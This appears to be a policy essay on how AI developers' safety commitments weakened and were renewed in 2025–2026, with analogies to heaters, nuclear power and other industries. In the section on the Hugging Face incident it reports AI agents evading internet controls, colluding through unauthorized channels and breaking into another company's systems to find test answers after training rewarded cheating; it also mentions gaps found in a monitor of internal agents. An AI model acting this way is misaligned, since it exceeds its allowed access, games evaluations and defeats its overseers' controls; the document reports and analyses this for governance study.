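The promise to publish a report on each important new model is much easier to check. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a report, describing the release as experimental. It published a short report about three weeks later and a longer one in June that covered tests for dangerous abilities. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November and published a report on the model's dangerous abilities the same month.

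OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. It used a label to put a product outside the usual expectations, as Tesla had with "driver assistance".

xAI's lapse was more serious. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report, a day after an earlier version of its chatbot had praised Hitler on the social network X. It was also late with the framework it had promised in Seoul. It had published a draft in February 2025 and then missed its own May deadline for the final version. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the Grok 4 release reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. On 20 August, six weeks after the release, xAI published both the framework and a report on Grok 4.

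Much of this disapproval came from people in the same profession, as one would expect if publishing a report had become a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. The disapproval may have persuaded xAI to act. But European rules for general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August, and xAI had just agreed to follow the safety part of the accompanying code, so the law explains the timing equally well. At least one major customer was not deterred, since the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million six days after the Hitler posts.

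### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can publish a missing report within a few weeks, but it could lose its place in the market if it pauses development. Several developers have added competitor clauses to their frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of the 13 organizations with frameworks compared their own risks with competitors' in some way.

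| Date | Company | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting the government |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Might adopt its safeguards only if other developers adopted similar ones |
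| February 2025 | Meta | Would class a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe couldn't happen without that particular model |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Might adjust its safeguards if another developer's dangerous model lacked comparable ones |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Dropped its February wording, but might still reduce security if similar public models had less |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Would guarantee its strongest safeguards only if it had a clear lead or its competitors had strong safeguards too |

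OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are stronger. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards would prevent less harm in this situation because the other developer's model would already have made the world more dangerous.

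In terms of the heater example, OpenAI has set itself a threshold of one, because a single careless rival is enough to trigger the clause. The damage is limited because OpenAI must still keep stronger safeguards than that rival. If every developer had the same clause, their safeguards could fall almost to the level of the most careless company's, but not below it. But if that company then cut its safeguards again, the others could cut theirs further too.

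### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but it removed that language on 24 February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

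The new policy retains two promises to delay a model if necessary. Both concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers in sensitive fields. One applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The February policy didn't oblige Anthropic to delay if several companies had highly capable models and one of them was careless, so a single careless competitor could release Anthropic from its promise.

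Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where neither promise applied. The statement makes Anthropic's intention public, but outsiders would find it hard to show that the company had failed to strongly consider pausing.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. It still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor introduces at a similar cost. The change mainly affects future models. For example, Anthropic now only recommends that the whole industry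 adopt security strong enough to stop hostile governments from stealing a model's weights.

People disagree about how much the old promise was worth. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always reserved the right to abandon key promises if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund blame Anthropic for not correcting that impression. They also accept one of Anthropic's other criticisms of the old policy, that it gave the company a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

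On balance, Williams and Freund think it better for Anthropic to be honest than to retain a promise it wouldn't honour. But they also think the promise made releasing a dangerous model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. A broken promise makes a simple news story, whereas few people will read a long report concluding that the risk is high but the release is justified. The revision therefore reduced the risk to Anthropic's reputation in the situation where the public would most want it to hold back.

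### Does matching a careless rival add risk?

OpenAI and Anthropic both assume that a company can sometimes relax its safeguards to near a rival's level without making the world much more dangerous. Williams and colleagues argue that this is true only under narrow conditions, which depend on the kind of harm.

The assumption is most plausible for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from one unprotected model, protecting the others may achieve little. But this is true only if the terrorist knows which model is unprotected, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using two models together. Williams and her co-authors doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

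The harm from accidents depends on how many people use the system. A chatbot that worsens mental illness harms the people who talk to it, so a second careless chatbot adds to the harm if it reaches anyone new.

The assumption is weakest for the danger that people lose control of an AI system, because each careless developer adds another chance of disaster. If, for example, five developers each had an independent 2% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be 9.6%. If one developer paused, that would fall to 7.8%, a reduction of almost a fifth.

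Anthropic would reply that its pause would change what the others did. In this example, the pause would not reduce the overall risk if losing Anthropic's research and influence raised each of the other four companies' risk from 2% to 2.5%. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much safer one careful company makes its rivals. Nobody has measured this, and any company can persuade itself that the industry would be worse without it.

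A company also has to establish that its rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would add little risk. If it has an 80% chance of being right about each, and the errors are independent, it has only about an even chance of being right about all three. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't determine whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold, and applied the stronger protections anyway. Rivals' safeguards are harder still to assess because developers keep some of them secret. The unilateralist's curse also applies here, since the company that most underestimates a rival's safeguards will be the first to lower its own.

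Small changes could also add up. If six companies each relaxed their safeguards five times, and each change increased the total risk by 2%, the risk would be 81% higher. Every company could truthfully claim that its contribution was small. Williams and her co-authors observe that no aviation regulator would let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Using a competitor clause might also be legally risky. A company that introduces a safeguard and later removes it can hardly tell a court that it didn't foresee the danger. Williams and her co-authors compare this to the case of a worker who gets cancer after working in several asbestos mines. Each mine's owner could argue that the other mines would have made him ill anyway, but some courts would hold all the owners responsible. This legal risk may discourage developers from using the clauses they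 have written. Williams and her co-authors discuss what the clauses permit but don't describe a case in which a company has used one.

### The July 2026 review

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides the broadest evidence of a retreat. The institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. It concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their promises to pause unilaterally as danger approached, and that some had cited competitors' behaviour. The reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

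Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, said in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had made pausing conditional on what their competitors do, while Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped the promise to pause entirely. Her account of Anthropic's policy is slightly too harsh, because it leaves out the company's promise to delay if it has a clear lead.

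These four companies still received the best grades from Future of Life Institute reviewers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A company that has never promised to pause can't weaken that promise, so counting retreats alone would make the most careless companies look the most reliable. Mistral and Z.ai most clearly broke a promise. Both had agreed in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025, and 16 months later the institute was still urging each to publish a full one.

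Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who worry about advanced AI, so a different panel might have given higher grades. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. These objections apply more to the grades than to the finding that promises had weakened. Anthropic's policy documents confirm that it dropped its promise, and OpenAI's framework contains the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards.

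There is also evidence of progress. At the end of 2023, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues counted 13 organizations that had done so by October 2025, including ten of the original 16 Seoul signatories. Five of the nine companies in the index answered the institute's questions, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that there had been almost no interest at first. The institute publishes the grades to put pressure on companies' reputations, so the fact that these companies answered suggests they care at least a little about the result. Six companies made further promises by signing a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

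The law may explain much of this growth. The institute says that five of the companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Publishing a framework also costs much less than stopping work on a valuable model, which may be why frameworks became more common while the promise to pause became weaker.

### A limit that cost Anthropic a customer

Early in 2026 Anthropic lost a major customer, the US Defense Department, because it refused to allow its models to be used in autonomous weapons or for domestic surveillance. The department wanted to use them without restriction. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that the department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

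Anthropic's loss resembles that of a heater company that holds back. But OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, so it may have thought it was keeping to similar limits. Critics replied that its agreement allowed broad military use, including surveillance of American citizens. OpenAI was also probably talking to the department before Anthropic lost its place, since it is unlikely to have negotiated the deal in a few hours. The pressure to drop the limits came from the department, as the buyer, and a competitor only made it easier for the department to refuse Anthropic's terms.

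Anthropic's two restrictions were what remained of a wider norm. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic's remaining limits allowed people to use its models to help choose targets, and the index's reviewers criticized the company over a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran.

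Consumers seem to have approved of Anthropic's refusal. Its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. The chart doesn't measure how much those users paid or how long they stayed, but the surge suggests that a well-publicized act of restraint can attract customers. Only days earlier, Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause, which evidently didn't stop people from downloading the app. Perhaps few of them had heard about the change, since a quarrel with the government gets far more attention than a revised policy document.

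The government's label has outlasted the news coverage. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld it two to one, although a court in California had found a parallel label to be unconstitutional retaliation, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November.

### Did one company's retreat cause the others?

Competitor clauses spread differently from the breach in the heater example. Anthropic, which both Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute rated highest, had the earliest clause in the table and broadened it in 2024. Google DeepMind and Meta added theirs in February 2025, probably because the deadline they had accepted in Seoul fell that month.

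Some imitation is likely, because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. In March 2026 Williams and Freund worried that others would use Anthropic's latest revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Four months later the institute reported weaker promises at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI had written its clause ten months before Anthropic's revision, so it can't have been copying that revision. Google DeepMind and Meta may have been influenced by Anthropic, but the order of events alone doesn't prove it.

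Like Google after ChatGPT, Anthropic acted because it expected a loss, not in response to a breach. It wrote that no rival had yet forced it to make that choice.

A simpler explanation is that the promises became harder to keep. When Anthropic first promised to pause, in 2023, no model was close to its most serious danger thresholds, so the promise barely constrained the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, so it wasn't ignoring the danger. The same rise in capabilities would have made every developer's promises harder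 to keep at about the same time, even if none of them had been watching the others.

Other pressures affected the whole industry. Karnofsky thought sufficient regulation was unlikely and that no company could yet achieve the highest level of security against theft. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

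Rivals matter even in this explanation, because each company's fear of falling behind depends on what it expects the others to do. A company that adopts a competitor clause announces that its restraint is conditional, which could make its rivals less confident that anyone will hold back. The clause could also reassure them, since a promise to be careful if everyone else is gives them a reason to go along. If developers could reliably check one another's safeguards and then restored their promises to pause, that would suggest that distrust had been the main obstacle. If they still refused, the likelier reason would be what they stood to lose by pausing.

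## Did the incidents of 2026 give AI developers a shared fear again?

In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its AI models had broken into another company's computers without being asked to. The same month, the Future of Life Institute reported that four leading developers had weakened their promises to pause. By the end of September, the heads of the largest American developers had called for slower progress and signed a joint statement on safety. These events test the idea that a crisis makes companies' fortunes depend on one another. The Bhopal disaster seems to have done so in the chemical industry, where Barnett and King found that an ordinary accident at one company cost the others almost four times as much after the disaster as before it. If OpenAI's failure had a similar effect, AI developers should since have accepted some costly restraint that no law required.

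### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it disclosed that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, cooperated through channels they weren't supposed to have, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. According to an outside investigation described in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), about 700 agents took part.

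OpenAI could have noticed the unauthorized activity sooner. It admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen some of it in late May. The company had software for spotting such behaviour but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. Uber had made a similar mistake when it filmed its test drivers but rarely watched the recordings.

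Other developers then checked their own tests. Anthropic found three intrusions it had missed, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the company's total had reached four by late September. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. After Uber's fatal crash, Waymo's chief executive had said that Waymo's software would probably have avoided the collision. Anthropic and Meta could not make a similar claim, and anyone who had begun to suspect the whole industry in July was right.

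### How people reacted

Some of the first pressure on OpenAI came from within the industry. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes calls for a fuller explanation three days after the announcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A week after the announcement, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research.

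Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's announcement was public relations first and an apology second (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). Whatever OpenAI's motives, a model that can break into another company's systems looks powerful as well as unsafe, and some customers want powerful models. A fire only makes a heater look worse, so an AI company may lose less from a frightening failure than a heater company would.

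Surveys show that Americans were already wary of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, based on interviews that ended two days before OpenAI's announcement, found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Respondents judged the leaders as a group, so the result doesn't show whether people blamed OpenAI more than its rivals.

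The incident may have changed what people could imagine going wrong. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the political message-testing firm Engagious, reports that respondents found warnings of catastrophe plausible only when the firm gave them a real example of harm, the Hugging Face story. This fits Slovic and Weber's argument that an accident causes most alarm when people see it as a sign of worse to come. OpenAI encouraged that view by calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and by predicting that other developers' models would soon be able to do the same. Both statements may well be true, but they also helped OpenAI by presenting its failure as everyone's problem.

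Politicians reacted more slowly. In early August the White House met the largest AI companies to discuss how it would regulate frontier models. By September, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban the most advanced systems. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire public warning. The companies' leaders called for slower development more than seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, so the incident was probably only one of several reasons for their call.

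### Nine hours in September

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, at 10 a.m. in Washington on Saturday 12 September. Amodei argued that developers had to slow down to avoid disasters such as rogue AI agents taking over the internet, which he thought could happen within six months. An hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m., although Hassabis said the details needed work.

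Musk's support was the most surprising. Berkowitz notes that he had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, though he had signed an open letter in 2023, before xAI had a product, asking for a six-month pause. xAI had also been among the most careless developers, releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. In the heater example, a company with that attitude is the most likely to break the norm, so its agreement matters more to the others than agreement from a company they already trusted.

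The four statements turned private worries into common knowledge, which Askell and colleagues thought could be critical for starting cooperation.

But an endorsement on social media costs almost nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer sees a 30% chance that a rival will really hold back. A sincere rival would endorse the essay 95% of the time, and an insincere one 80% of the time, because refusing would look bad. After seeing the endorsement, the developer should raise its estimate to

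(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 34%.

In the earlier example, a heater company would hold back only if it was more than 37.5% sure that its rival would too. An endorsement that nearly everyone would give isn't enough to make it that sure.

Amodei did make an offer that would be easier to check. Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, whatever its competitors did. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would follow. Altman added that the company could start addressing safety without waiting for new laws or an antitrust exemption. But six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued the developers, alleging that their support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement.

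### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, which also called it the Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips the others use. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company that trains and deploys frontier models must:

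1. monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and ensure that the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the monitoring works;
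4. make an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the teams' and auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The point about hacking is a direct response to that summer's incidents, and the outside audits could catch a company that monitors its models badly. In the DNA industry, customers could learn little about whether a company's screening worked from its membership in a consortium. But none of the four points requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, and a bad audit that stays with the board can't damage the company's reputation.

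Amodei had asked for a slowdown 17 days before the commitment, but none of its points requires a company to slow down. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had promised more in Seoul in 2024, when they agreed not to develop or release a model they couldn't make safe enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says that on the day of the signing, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the hacking began.

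Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. A company that breaks it therefore risks little more than disapproval. The government could still punish a careless company informally, for instance by refusing to buy from it. But the developer it had penalized that year was Anthropic, after a dispute in which the company insisted on keeping limits.

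Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the commitment as a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) called it a positive step that left questions open. Alex Pascal, who directs a centre on internet policy at Harvard, thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the danger.

### What the companies did next

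OpenAI and Anthropic had already gone further than the joint document required before they signed it, and both made new moves in November.

| When | Who | Step | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Kept its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold | No |
| September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Promised outside evaluators the access that staff have | No |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January | No |
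| 30 November | Anthropic | Promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more powerful AI | No |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | Yes |
| December | The signatories | Agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year | They promised jointly |

Amodei announced Anthropic's measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use it to improve security and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Delaying valuable work is a better sign of sincerity than an endorsement. If a sincere rival would delay such work half the time and an insincere one a tenth of the time, seeing a delay should raise the estimated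 chance that the rival is sincere from 30%, as in the earlier example, to 68%.

Anthropic's six-week training delay probably has a tiny effect on the danger itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors haven't stopped their own training. It also suggests that Anthropic lost less ground to competitors than a six-week delay would imply, which makes the delay weaker evidence of sincerity.

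The 14-day wait roughly indicates how much Anthropic's restraint depends on its rivals. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law under which every leading developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. Amodei called it an experiment and may lengthen it, but one would expect a shorter wait from a company that fears falling behind if it waits alone.

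OpenAI's proposal tries to solve that problem by holding everyone to the same limit. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that a developer should have to show it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each of a series of limits, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

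(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, while one that always gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5. A breach would be much easier to identify if a firm committed to a number like this than if it promised to pause "as appropriate".

Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he doubted the measure would work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected developers to respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. That shift could make the danger worse. According to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident,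 one such training run rewarded models for increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made them more likely to cheat in the hacking test.

The companies kept releasing stronger models. Meta introduced its most capable ones 13 days after signing the Joint Commitment. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on its index of AI abilities and beaten the earlier trend. These models were probably well under way before September, so their release doesn't show that the companies' promises were empty, but no slowdown was visible yet in the results.

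### Alarm, reputation, law or advantage?

The companies' leaders said they were alarmed, and some of their actions support this. OpenAI had stopped valuable training before any of the four leaders publicly called for a slowdown, and said that stopping had caused significant costs and delays. Anthropic reported intrusions that nobody outside the company had noticed. A company worried only about its image might have stayed silent, as staff at Cruise did about the worst part of its collision, but Anthropic may also have feared that somebody would find out later.

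OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. In October, METR published the gaps the researchers had found, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI wanted both outside scrutiny and control over it.

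AI developers had reasons to share a fear of reputational damage, but their valuations weaken the case that they did. The signatories wrote that each company should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the developers were "moving together as one". Distrust of AI companies' leaders was widespread enough to worry every company. But investors don't seem to have expected a collapse in trust. Two months after the incident, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic was preparing a share sale that might value it at more than $2 trillion. Both figures might have been higher without the incidents, but companies valued so highly can't have thought that one more failure would soon ruin them all.

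Fear of stricter law explains the timing better. The leaders made their statements less than eight weeks before congressional elections, when legislators were looking for ways to act. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. A ban like the one Sanders proposed would have hit careful and careless developers equally hard, even if customers had completely trusted the careful ones. Barnett and King distinguish this kind of collective sanction from a shared reputation.

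The signatories probably didn't all want the same thing, though. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation wouldn't have published Amodei's November plan, which would let the government block risky training and require risk assessments and outside tests. He may have hoped to replace a harsher law with one he had helped design, but Trump opposed any new federal legislation. A voluntary document with no penalties was close to ideal for a company that agreed with Trump.

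David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, questioned the companies' motives. On the day of the September statements, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that they were either trying to influence the election or seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. In November, he repeated the charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's plan.

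Such rules could favour large companies. If auditors, internal checks and a board committee cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on them, while one with $50 million would spend 40%. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were already complaining in August that they couldn't see the rules the government was discussing with the biggest ones.

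Sacks's charge doesn't fit the Joint Commitment, because it binds only the companies that signed it. If anything, it gives smaller rivals an advantage, since they can skip the audits. Sacks also praised the signatories for "accepting responsibility". The charge is more plausible against a compulsory law, but such a law's effect would depend on whether it exempted small developers or applied only to the most powerful models.

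Anthropic also partly met Sacks's challenge. It delayed its own training though no law required it to, almost four weeks after the election, when the announcement could no longer win anyone votes. But the Democrats' victory had made stricter regulation more likely, so the company still had a political reason to look responsible. The delay was too small to show whether this was its main motive.

### The developers who didn't sign

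Even a sincere agreement among six American companies leaves out many developers who could cause a similar incident. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having the same second thoughts. DeepSeek and Z.ai, two leading Chinese developers, were not part of the Joint Commitment. They might lose some foreign customers after a hearing in Congress or a drop in American trust, but the Chinese government decides whether they can operate at home.

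Amodei accepts that this limits how far American companies can slow down. He argued in his essay that if they gave up more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them and create a serious danger to national security. As an invented example, suppose American developers are eight months ahead and halve their speed, while Chinese developers continue as before. The lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after 16 months. If the American developers cut their speed by only a tenth, the lead would last 80 months. If Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, they might slow down too, and the lead would last longer.

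He therefore wants a series of agreements with China, starting with the easiest. Governments could first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then agree to test models before release, and eventually limit how fast AI systems can develop better versions of themselves. He compares the last step to Cold War treaties that capped each side's missiles. Missiles are much easier to count than improvements to software, so the comparison better explains why both sides might want a limit than how they would check it.

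The Joint Commitment asks companies to monitor their models while people are using them, but the developer of an *open model*, which anyone can download and run, can't monitor it on somebody else's computer or withdraw it after an incident. Blame is also harder to assign, since the user may have changed the model or removed its safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models and with illegally resold access to other models. If victims never learn which model an attacker used, its developer has little reason to fear for its reputation.

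Delangue disagrees that openness is the danger. Hugging Face used open models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's closed ones, and he argued afterwards that no single company working in secret could make AI safe. Open models give defenders tools they can inspect and run without a large developer's permission. But they give attackers the same tools, and OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities involved in the July incident. Once they do, any group with enough computing power could repeat it, including groups that have no brand to protect and take no part in White House talks.

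## What can keep a norm in place when the fear is not shared?

A company with no brand to protect won't hold back for fear of a scandal, but others can give it different reasons to be careful. In the heater example, the start-up gained $10 million by selling the overnight heater and expected to lose $5 million from a fire. It sold, and three larger companies followed. Keeping the norm in place requires changing only the start-up's decision, since the larger companies would have held back if it had. A penalty of more than $5 million would be enough if it were certain to be imposed. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, the penalty has to be more than $20 million.

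| Remedy | What it changes for the start-up | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties from other companies | Selling costs it membership, insurance or business partners | It never joined, or antitrust law forbids the penalty |
| Reputations that outsiders can tell apart | Buyers can avoid it and stay with careful rivals | Outsiders can't check who is careful |
| Compulsory insurance | It pays for the danger every year, before any fire | Insurers misjudge the danger |
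| Law | Selling brings a fine, or officials forbid it | Officials don't find out, or the fine is too small |

### How nuclear operators police one another

The American nuclear power industry combined several of these remedies after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the aftermath *Hostages of Each Other* because plant owners had realized that one company's accident could ruin them all.

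That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams to inspect each plant, grades the plant and recommends improvements. The public doesn't see the grades, but the heads of the other companies do, so the chief executive of a badly run plant has to face those peers.

A bad grade also costs money. After the accident, the owners set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a *mutual*, which is an insurer owned by its customers. It covers damage to a plant and the cost of replacing its electricity during a long shutdown. Trout explains that an operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and that INPO's inspections affect the premium. An operator that left INPO would therefore lose its NEIL insurance as well as its standing with other operators.

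If neither works, INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the plants and can close them. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) mentions two occasions on which INPO showed the Commission its assessment of a plant. The Commission then carried out its own inspections, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Trout, drawing on Rees, describes how INPO got one plant owner's two most senior executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the Commission.

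A shared financial risk had not produced this system on its own. Since 1975, federal law had required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but only after the accident happened. Trout points out that the operators did not create a mutual insurer or an effective inspectorate until after the Three Mile Island accident. A bill that may never come is easier to ignore than a premium due every year.

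Shared fear could also make the owners secretive. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. Settling protected the industry's reputation, but it did nothing for safety and kept evidence from the public.

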